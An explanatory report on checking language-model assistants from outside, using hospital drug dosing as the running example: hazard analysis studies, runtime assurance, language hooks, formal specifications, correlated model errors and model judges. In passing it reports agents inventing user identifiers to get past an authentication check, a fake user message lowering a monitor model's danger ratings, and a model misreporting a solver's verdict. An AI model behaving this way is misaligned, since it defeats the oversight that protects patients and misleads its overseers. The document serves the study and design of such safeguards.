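STPA is slow because analysts must consider every type of unsafe action for every controller, so a hospital might ask a language model to help. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, found ChatGPT inadequate on its own, but thought that experts who worked with it repeatedly might do better than experts alone. Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to apply systems thinking when used alone. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*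 (2026) tested models on HAZOP, a different method common in chemical plants, and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they generated were semantically valid.

In *SAFARI*, which reports the largest of these tests, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from real carmaking projects, all about a car that drives forward when it shouldn't. They gave nine models the traffic situation and asked them to describe the hazard and rate the risk. The models were good at naming who was in danger, and Wu and colleagues call their hazard descriptions plausible. But no model scored above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well its descriptions matched the experts' chain of events.

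The models rated risk poorly. The car industry's standard combines severity, exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it into a required safety level. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that weights each level equally, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous mistake more common. Among cases that experts thought needed a special safety level, the share that models rated as needing none rose from 14.9 to 41 per cent. The test covers one type of malfunction, and stronger models are now available, but a hospital shouldn't let a model set its required failure rate without evidence that the model can do this work.

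A weak AI draft can also make the human analysts worse at finding hazards. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI's list spend their time checking it and look less for what it left out. They may also drop a hazard of their own because the AI didn't mention it. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's figure of 60 to 70 per cent for the share of effort spent on checking is an estimate. But Siddique's practical advice, that analysts should write their own list before asking the AI what they have missed, takes little effort to follow.

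An AI tool used for hazard analysis needs a hazard analysis of its own, because its mistakes can end up in the safety requirements. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool around language models and then applied STPA to the tool. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model, a model version that changed without notice, a tampered system description that steered the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The tool now records each call and the model version, and it blocks the email until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for overriding the block.

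Ordinary software in the tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type, so a model can't silently skip one. The number of unsafe control actions listed still depended heavily on the model. On three conventional systems, including a medical infusion pump, one model listed an average of 45 per system and another listed 183. No practising safety engineers have scored the results, so we can't tell whether the longer list is better.

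The hospital's pharmacists and nurses, including an agency nurse who remembers what confused her on her first shift, could draw up the first list of hazards. The group could then use a model to generate possible additions, and a pharmacist could record why the group accepted or rejected each one.

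## Building checks outside the model

A hospital that rents its model can't repair it, so the hospital has to control the hazards on its list from outside the model. Safety engineers have a standard arrangement for a component they can't trust. The component proposes an action, something simpler checks it, and a safe fallback takes over if the check fails.

### Propose, check and fall back

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how an automatic system saved a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, twice ordered the student over the radio to recover. As he called a third time, the system took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet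 above the ground.

The system only had to calculate that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not work out what was wrong with the pilot, and the calculation would have been the same if a computer had been flying. This makes the pattern attractive for language models. A hospital can check a dose without understanding the model that proposed it, and much of the evidence for the check still applies when the developer updates the model. A classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces to 2001. In this design, a decision module lets an unverified, high-performance component act until the system nears the edge of its safe range, then switches control to a verified fallback.

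A check has to act before harm becomes inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. If the brakes can slow a car at a rate a, and the wall is a distance d away, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2ad)

and the brakes must come on before the car exceeds it. On the ward, the last chance to act comes just before the nurse gives the drug. A pharmacist who reads the stored conversation the next morning can't protect that patient.

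Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when a safety guarantee holds whatever the proposing component does, even if it is hostile. The component must be able to act only through the check. There must be separate evidence that the fallback is safe. The checker must also determine which actions are acceptable without relying on the proposal, and none of those actions may be unsafe.

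Many systems break the last condition by testing one proposal at a time and having the model try again after each rejection. If the test wrongly passes a fraction α of bad proposals, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k bad proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 5 per cent, that chance is 40 per cent after ten tries and 92 per cent after 50. A fixed table of dose limits applies the same limits to every attempt, but a second language model may judge each attempt differently. The hospital could allow one retry and then send the nurse to the pharmacist.

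Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every checker. Take two situations that call for different decisions, and let δ measure how different they look to the checker, from 0 for identical to 1 for unmistakable. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is now the chance of allowing something unsafe and β the chance of withholding something useful. Consider again the patient whose record gives a weight of 80 kilograms, although the true figure is now 65. The record looks just as it would if the patient still weighed 80, so δ is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 100 per cent. A program that always passes 400 milligrams will allow an overdose for this patient, and one that always blocks it will deny the right dose to a patient who really does weigh 80. Better software won't help if it has only the same record to work from, but weighing the patient will.

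Blocking also works less well when the component proposing actions can look for a way round it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one, software blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A different system had the model replace each forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the task-completion score rose from 66.1 to 70.6. Each result comes from a single study, so the hospital can't assume similar figures, but it can count both how many wrong doses the software blocks and how often nurses get the right dose in time.

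An aircraft can fall back on flying level, but the hospital has no equally safe option, because showing no dose is itself a hazard when the patient needs the drug. Its fallback must be another source for the dose, such as the printed guide or the pharmacist on call. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language-model advice for industrial plants, uses the same pattern but without the formal guarantees of a verified control system. Engineers can calculate where a diving aircraft will be in five seconds, but they can't calculate what a nurse will do after reading advice about antibiotics.

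### How language hooks work

The language hooks that de Mijolla and colleagues introduced in December 2024 run checks while the model is still writing. In programming, a hook is code that intercepts another program and changes what it does. A language hook has three parts:

- The program, p, takes the text so far, including the question, and returns it either changed or unchanged.
- The trigger, τ, classifies the text, returning 1 if running the program looks worthwhile and 0 if it doesn't.
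- The eligibility rule, e, uses the record of which hooks have already run to decide whether this one may run now.

In the experiments, each hook could run only once between sentences, which prevented endless loops. A priority order, σ, determines which hook goes first when several are ready. The software then follows a loop:

1. The model writes one sentence.
2. The software finds every eligible hook whose trigger returns 1.
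3. If there are any, it runs the one with the highest priority and returns to step 2 with the revised text.
4. If there are none, it looks for a sign that the answer is complete, such as the words "Final answer:". It then either stops or returns to step 1.

Suppose the hospital's assistant uses a retriever hook, which looks up facts, and a calculator hook, which checks arithmetic. A nurse asks how much of a drug to give a 65-kilogram patient. The hospital's guide sets the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the model begins its answer, "The dose is 6 milligrams per kilogram."

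The retriever hook triggers because the sentence contains a fact that someone could look up. Its program has an auxiliary language model write five search queries and keeps the top three results for each. The auxiliary model then rewrites the sentence with those results in its context: "Reference [1] gives a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram." Because the new sentence cites a reference, the program keeps it and adds the passage to the context. If the rewrite had cited nothing, the program would have kept the original sentence, with its wrong dose.

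The retriever hook has already run, and the calculator hook finds no calculation to check, so the model continues: "The patient weighs 65 kilograms and needs 5 × 65 = 335 milligrams." We assume the retriever hook finds nothing to add. The calculator hook triggers, and its program has the auxiliary model write the calculation as code. SymPy, an ordinary mathematics package, returns 325. The auxiliary model corrects the sentence and deletes any text after the calculation, so that the main model doesn't continue from the wrong figure. The main model then writes "Final answer: 325 milligrams", and the loop ends once no hook triggers.

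The calculator hook comes last in the priority order because a calculation is worth checking only once its facts are settled. The hook can't check those facts, so it would have passed a correct calculation that used the patient's old weight.

### What the experiments found

De Mijolla and colleagues found that hooks improved accuracy on problems with hard arithmetic without reducing it on easier ones, though they tested gpt-3.5-turbo, so the scores are dated. On 500 questions from GSM-HARD, a set of school word problems with the numbers made much larger, the model got 52.2 per cent right with hooks and 44.2 per cent with plain step-by-step prompting. A rival method, in which the model writes a program for the whole problem, scored 55.8 per cent. On the original problems, with ordinary numbers, hooks scored 80.0 per cent and plain prompting 79.8 per cent, a difference of one question.

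Nearly half the answers to the hard questions were still wrong. Enlarging the numbers had produced things like negative salaries, so some questions made little sense, and the model often refused to answer them. After the researchers removed every question with a negative or fractional answer, the model with hooks still missed 41 per cent of the remaining 326. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the answer will be wrong if the model has set up the wrong sum.

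Their third hook, the guardrail hook, runs when the model declines to answer. It starts a new sentence with "From reference [x] we learn that", although reference [x] doesn't exist. The model completes the sentence, and the hook replaces the opening with "We make a guess that". De Mijolla and colleagues tried this on two sets of encyclopaedia-style questions and scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

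| Questions | F1 on HotpotQA | F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered unprompted | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| The model declined, and the hook made it guess | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| The model declined, and the hook made it guess with retrieval available | 45.0 | 52.2 |

The model scored much lower on the questions it had declined (second row), so its refusals were informative. Retrieval raised its scores on those questions to about the level of the ones it had not declined, and above that level on one set. De Mijolla and colleagues take this as a promising sign for pairing a less constrained model with external validation.

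The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the scores suggest. Retrieval gave the model more information, but the experiment had no check to withhold answers that were still wrong. The researchers also didn't report how the model performs when it has the retrieved passages but may decline to answer, which is the arrangement a hospital would want. F1 gives no credit for declining, so a forced guess can only raise the score, even though a wrong dose on a ward is much worse than a call to the pharmacist.

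The guardrail hook replaces an internal safeguard with an external one, although the paper's ethics section recommends using both together. De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that forced guesses may be hallucinations, so the program labels them. The hospital should leave this hook out. If the assistant declines even after a search, the nurse should get the pharmacist's number.

The hooks also depended on other language models. A small OpenAI model, curie, ran the triggers, and gpt-3.5-turbo handled most of the tasks inside the programs. In the calculator hook, SymPy was the only step that did not use a language model. If the auxiliary model had miscopied 335 as 325, the sum would have passed SymPy's check and the wrong dose would have stayed on the screen.

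If a trigger misses a sentence, that sentence is not checked. When de Mijolla and colleagues made the hooks trigger less often, scores fell towards those of plain prompting, while making them trigger more often did no harm. A hospital should therefore check every dose. The framework allows hand-written rules as triggers, so the hospital could write one that matches any number followed by a unit of weight.

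Language hooks edit text and let the model continue, so they lack the safe fallback of the engineering pattern. A later paper, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), uses some hooks that run before an agent's action and others that run afterwards and can reject it. One hook passes the agent's edited file to a proof checker, which must accept the file before the attempt counts.

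### Calculations, rules and limits

A proof checker is one of several kinds of check that the hospital could use.

| Kind of check | What it can establish | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and code execution | That a calculation gives the stated result | The right formula and inputs | A correct sum with the wrong weight or unit |
| Rules and databases | That a value is present, listed or within a limit | Complete and current rules | A permitted value that is wrong for this patient |
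| Formal proof | That software meets a specification for every input it covers | A specification in mathematical language | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |
| Comparison with documents | That a statement matches a source | The right passage in the right edition | Close paraphrases, omissions and errors in the source |
| A second model | That the text looks doubtful to another model | Evidence of how often its judgements are right | Misleading text, and errors that both models make |
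| A person | That the answer makes sense for this patient | Expertise, time and the power to stop the action | Haste, fatigue and too much trust in the software |

Running code guarantees only that the calculation is carried out exactly as written. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 1,100 cases covering 55 clinical calculators, such as estimates of kidney function. They gave two small open models the right formula and the right values from each patient's note. The larger model got 83.5 per cent of cases right when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5 per cent when it wrote code for a computer to run. The smaller model improved from 72.0 to 75.3 per cent, which could be due to chance.

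A hand-written library of 22 calculators got all 440 of the cases it covered right and declined the other 660. The larger model's code got 98.6 per cent of the same 440 right. When the larger model had to recall the formula and find the values itself, its score over all 1,100 cases fell to 44.7 per cent. In one mistake, a model used the heart rate as the breathing rate, and the code ran without error on the wrong number.

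Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had supplied to the models were wrong or incomplete, and they reran the tests with corrected ones. They flagged 16 of the calculators for concerns about the version, use or coefficients. They recommend using a verified library where one exists, using generated code where none does, and abstaining where neither is trustworthy. For doses, the hospital could send nurses to the pharmacist instead of using generated code whenever its own calculator doesn't cover a drug.

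The inputs need their own check. In *LabFactory* (2026), a clinical calculator records the evidence for each value it takes from a patient's note, and further checks flag implausible numbers and inconsistent units. The hospital's assistant could likewise show the weight it used and the date it was measured, so that a nurse can see the measurement is four months old.

Rules can also stop the model from answering before it has the facts. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system for a sworn expert witness in Germany who writes damage reports on medical devices. Before the model writes a section, the software checks that the expert has entered the necessary facts. Some rules accept either of two sets of facts, and others demand more when a safety-critical word appears. The hospital could require

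W ∧ (¬R ∨ K)

before the assistant answers. Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". W is true if the record holds a weight from the past week, R if the drug's dose depends on kidney function, and K if a current kidney result is available. A missing result would then stop the answer only when the drug requires one. For the rule to work without a language model, the nurse would need to choose the drug from a list.

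Checking that a value exists does not establish that it is right. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives an example from language research. Software can check that a word is in a dictionary, but the word may still be wrong in its sentence.

With several checks, the hospital also has to decide how to combine them. It might add up warning scores and block an answer when the total reaches 0.6. If a wrong drug scores 0.5, an outdated weight 0.3 and a missing source 0.2, an answer whose only fault is the wrong drug scores 0.5 and still reaches the nurse. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, shows that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, every warning will block an answer by itself only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest score. Here the threshold would have to be at most 0.2, and adding up the scores would be unnecessary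 because any one warning would block the answer.

Zabolotnii's alternative is a list of mandatory checks, any of which can block the action if it fails or returns no result, so a lookup that times out would stop the answer. But no rule for combining checks can make up for a missing one. On a separate set of test cases for coding agents, the list let through 35 of 79 planted faults because it had no check that could detect them.

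### A proof covers only what someone specified

Testing checks a program on some of its possible inputs, while a formal proof covers every input within its scope. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of the proof mechanically. The hospital could commission a proof that its checking program never passes a dose above the limit in the table. That would be a much stronger result than any number of successful tests, but it wouldn't show that the limit is right or that the patient's recorded weight is up to date.

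It might not even show that the program does what the pharmacists wanted. Suppose they want no dose above 500 milligrams for anyone, and none above 250 for a patient with kidney failure. With d for the dose and F for kidney failure, the right formula is

(d ≤ 500) ∧ (F → d ≤ 250)

where the arrow means "if … then". If the programmer leaves out the brackets, Lean reads the formula as

(d ≤ 500 ∧ F) → d ≤ 250

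This version allows a dose of 5,000 milligrams for anyone, because the "if" part is false for any dose above 500, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A quick test might miss the error, since the formula still blocks 400 milligrams for a patient with kidney failure. A program could be proved to follow this formula perfectly and still allow a tenfold overdose. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of software specifications, lists missing brackets of this kind among the errors it found. In 21 of the problems it examined, the specification was based on a complete misinterpretation of the task.

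Specialists also make errors in formal specifications. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its specifications extensively to match the intended behaviour.

A language model can translate ordinary English into formal rules, but a well-formed translation may have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1 per cent were grammatically valid, but 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would still have to check the meaning, because a program that checks answers against a wrong rule may find no violation in an unsafe answer.

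Translation can also hide the error that the check was supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In some cases, Lean rejected a statement until the software corrected the student's mistake, even though the software had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. On the ward, a translator might change "50 milligrams per kilogram" to a plausible 5, and the checker would approve the dose even though the nurse would still read 50.

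Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the formal rule before anyone proves anything about it, and try to break it with examples. A pharmacist who tried a 5,000-milligram dose would quickly find the missing brackets. *AI4SLT* (2026), a library of formal statistics, gives similar advice. Three of its goals were stated wrongly and survived several rounds of AI review before a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

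Some of this checking can run without a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules of language to derive the permissible meanings of a sentence, and a logic solver then tests whether the translation is equivalent. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows that a model can still misreport the solver's verdict, even when the translation and the solver are both right. The hospital can avoid this by having ordinary software display the checker's result.

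### Documents, second models and people

A proof works as a check because its correctness doesn't depend on the model that proposed the answer. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points out that many important questions about software can't be checked this way, because the evidence doesn't fit a formal rule. The same is true of many questions on a hospital ward, such as whether an explanation of a drug will mislead a nurse who is new to it.

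Checking output against source documents works best for exact values. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system accepts 03.11.2024 as the same date as 2024-11-03 and flags an identifier that doesn't match the source. For prose, it scores how similar each statement is to the source, and in tests it caught fewer invented statements than invented values. A false sentence can be worded almost the same as a true one, as with "give with food" and "do not give with food". The hospital should compare doses and units exactly, and use similarity scores only to choose which sentences a person should read.

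An omission is harder to find because the answer contains nothing to compare. The software has to start from the guide's entry and look for each required item in the answer. Sigloch and Benzmüller therefore compare in both directions.

A second model can read the whole answer and flag possible problems that no rule covers, but code is better for anything code can check. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them. The text under review can also influence the second model's verdict. Zabolotnii cites an experiment in which a model rated the danger of an agent's actions out of 10, and a rating of 3 or more paused the agent until a person decided. A fake message from the user lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below 3 in 12 of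 30 runs. The hospital can let a second model stop an answer, but the model's approval shouldn't override any other check.

A second model may be useful as a check mainly because it reads somewhat as people do. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that a logically valid statement can still mislead. "Some patients with kidney failure tolerate the full dose" may be true, but a nurse could take it as permission to give that dose. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for statements likely to give readers a false impression.

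People can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but they need time to do it. With Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, the expert spent half as long writing and twice as long on the final review, but still saved 30 per cent of his time overall. That result comes from one person and six reports, and the study didn't measure whether he trusted the software too much.

A reviewer also needs the means to stop the action. The F-16 instructor saw the danger and called out three times, but he couldn't fly the student's aircraft. Zabolotnii would treat a missing or overloaded reviewer as a failed check, so silence would never count as approval. An approval would also lapse if the facts behind it changed before anyone acted on it. If a patient's recorded weight changed after a pharmacist approved a dose, the pharmacist would have to review the dose again.

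### A check for each hazard

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because different properties become checkable at different stages. In the hospital, software can check the patient's record before the model runs and the dose after it responds, but only someone at the bedside can confirm the patient's identity.

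| What could go wrong | Check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's weight is out of date | A rule on the date of the measurement, before the model runs | The nurse weighs the patient |
| The kidney result hasn't arrived | A rule that requires a current result for drugs that need one | The nurse calls the pharmacist |
| The answer names the wrong drug | An exact match with the patient's prescription | The software withholds the answer |
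| The answer gives an adult dose for a child | An exact comparison with the guide's entry for the patient's age | The nurse calls the pharmacist |
| The arithmetic is wrong | The hospital's own calculator, run on every dose | The software withholds the answer |
| The warning is missing | A search of the answer for each warning in the guide's entry | The software shows the guide's own text |
| The dose stays on the screen for the next patient | A timer that clears the screen, and a look at the patient's wristband | The nurse asks again |
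| The software blocks a correct dose | A clock that starts when it withholds an answer | The pharmacist supplies a dose within five minutes |

None of these checks needs a second language model, and the hospital might not need the model to write the dose. Once the nurse has chosen the drug, ordinary software could display the guide's dosing line and the calculator's result, leaving the model to explain them. A model error could then make the explanation wrong without changing the dose. The explanation would still need checking, and a second model could help by flagging doubtful sentences for a pharmacist. The pharmacists would also need to put the guide's entry in a form that software can read and keep it current.

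The prescription check needs more work from the IT department because the lookup tool can't yet read prescriptions. Until it can, the nurse has to compare the drug's name with the chart, which is a weaker check at night than during the day.

Several rows depend on the same pharmacist. If one pharmacist covers the whole hospital at night, a faulty lookup tool could block every answer on every ward and leave all the nurses calling that pharmacist at once. The hospital should name a second person to call and keep a printed guide on each ward. It should also rehearse the fallback by turning the assistant off for an hour one night and timing how long nurses wait for a dose.

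## Measuring how much risk the checks remove

The hospital now has a check for each hazard, but it doesn't know how many wrong answers will still reach a nurse. To estimate that, it needs two rates for each check:

- detection rate = wrong answers the check stops / all wrong answers
- false-alarm rate = right answers the check stops / all right answers

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the checks have run. It depends on how many wrong answers get past every check and how much harm those answers do.

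### What a second check adds

Suppose 36 hospitals of the same size share the assistant and together receive about 10,000 answers a day. Two per cent of the answers, or 200 a day, contain a harmful error. The checking program catches 90 per cent of these, so it stops 180 and lets 20 through. That is 20 times the required maximum of 1 harmful error in 10,000 answers, which was based on the number of injuries the hospital would tolerate.

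The hospitals then add a language model that reads each answer, and it also stops 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If its misses are independent of the program's, it stops 18 of the remaining 20 and leaves 2. But both checks may miss the same answers. Suppose the reviewing model misses 12 of the 20 errors that the program missed, and only 8 of the 180 that the program caught. It still misses 20 of the 200, so its detection rate is 90 per cent, but 12 errors a day reach nurses instead of 2.

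The number of errors that remain is

W · (1 − d) · m

where W is the number of wrong answers, d is the program's detection rate, and m is the share of the program's misses that the reviewing model also misses. Two suppliers can each report an honest detection rate, and the hospital still won't know m until someone runs both checks on the same answers. Meeting the requirement would take an m of 5 per cent.

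The table assumes, as the requirement did, that one in 20 of the errors that reach a nurse injures a patient.

| Arrangement | Harmful errors reaching nurses, per day | Expected injuries, per day |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 200 | 10 |
| Checking program | 20 | 1 |
| Program and model, independent misses | 2 | 0.1 |
| Program and model, shared misses | 12 | 0.6 |
| Requirement | 1 | 0.05 |

The one-in-20 figure may not hold for the errors that get past the table of dose limits. Those errors could be either more dangerous or less dangerous than average, and they could be harder for a nurse to notice.

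### What false alarms do to reviewers

Suppose the checking program also stops 5 per cent of right answers. The assistant gives 9,800 right answers a day, so the program stops 490 of them along with the 180 wrong ones. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27 per cent, are real. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, most alarms are false because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

Each false alarm makes a nurse wait. If pharmacists take the full five minutes allowed to supply a dose, nurses across the 36 hospitals wait a total of about 41 hours a day because of the 490 false alarms, and some of their patients need the drug at once.

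False alarms also lead pharmacists to expect that an alarm is false. On a busy night, a pharmacist may be tempted to release every stopped answer without reading it, which would be the right decision 73 per cent of the time. If pharmacists release one in ten of the 180 answers that were correctly stopped, 18 wrong answers reach nurses in addition to the 20 that the program missed. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of letters that a model drafts and clinicians approve, points out that this arrangement assumes reviewers will catch every critical error, although reviewers do worse under real work pressure.

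Improving the assistant makes this problem worse. If an update cut the wrong answers from 200 a day to 20 and the program's two rates stayed the same, the program would raise 18 real alarms and 499 false ones, so fewer than 4 per cent would be real. Adding the reviewing model also makes the problem worse. If that model also stops 5 per cent of right answers, independently of the program, the two checks together hold up about 956 right answers a day.

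The best remedy is usually to find the rule that raises the most false alarms and correct it. If the table of limits has no entry for a high dose that cancer specialists prescribe every week, adding the entry removes those alarms without letting any other errors through.

### Errors that separate programs share

Engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the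 experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

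About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged.

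Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem and that voting might still work with more programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 combinations of software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous entry in the drug guide could likewise mislead the assistant and both of its checks.

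Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. A hospital that multiplies the miss rates of two checks could be wrong by a similar margin. It also cannot expect to prove independence when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

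### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models. When both models in a pair answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using the two best models is therefore a poor way to get independent checks.

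*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters.

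Some of this agreement arises because certain questions have a tempting wrong answer that almost any model would choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. It also measures how differently 38 models write by testing how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing a reviewing model that writes very differently from the assistant, rather than very similarly, might therefore roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but the study found an association and didn't test whether choosing models this way makes a system safer.

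A program that looks up a number in a table will probably differ from the assistant in more useful ways than a second model would. But an outdated weight in the patient's record would still lead both the program and the assistant to a wrong result.

### How well language models judge

Suppliers often describe a reviewing model by how often it agrees with human experts, but this figure can be misleading when errors are rare. At the 36 hospitals, a model that approved every answer would agree with a perfect pharmacist 98 per cent of the time and never stop an error. The checking program stops 180 of the 200 errors, but its false alarms would lower its agreement with the pharmacist to 94.9 per cent.

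Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each one passes an answer. The model that passes everything has a κ of 0, and the checking program has a κ of about 0.40.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. They agreed with human experts 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap is too large for chance alone to explain, although that is the explanation Norman and colleagues give. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85 per cent agreement would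 give a κ of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that experts called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference. A hospital comparing products should ask for both agreement and κ on the same set of answers.

The paper's title refers to judges that are consistent without being right. When the researchers repeated a question, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for consistency. But it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. A supplier who reported only the consistency score would make a poor judge look excellent.

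A model that judges answers well on one test may not do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.875 on JudgeBench, so some models can judge correctness well, at least on those questions.

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report κ as well as raw agreement.
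2. Show each pair of answers in both orders.
3. Run the test at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
5. If the judge is very consistent, confirm that it isn't also biased towards one position.

The hospitals' reviewing model sees one answer at a time, so pharmacists can't test it by swapping the order of two answers. They could instead change the order of the passages from the drug guide, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and count how often the verdict changes.

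Asking the same model to judge several times doesn't help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with a majority of five, because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

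A judge also scores answers too highly when they contain mistakes it makes itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, and often especially inflated for models from the same company.

### The cost of checking

Checks take time and computing power. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead in simulated customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. Dantas and colleagues cite this experiment, in which software blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions.

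Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open models in three arrangements. In the simplest, the model acted directly. In the second, the model planned each step, proposed an action, and checked it before it took effect. The third also gave the checking step the company's written rules. If the check rejected an action, the model could try again, but after three rejections the software let the latest proposal through. They ran every combination three times, for 2,970 runs in total.

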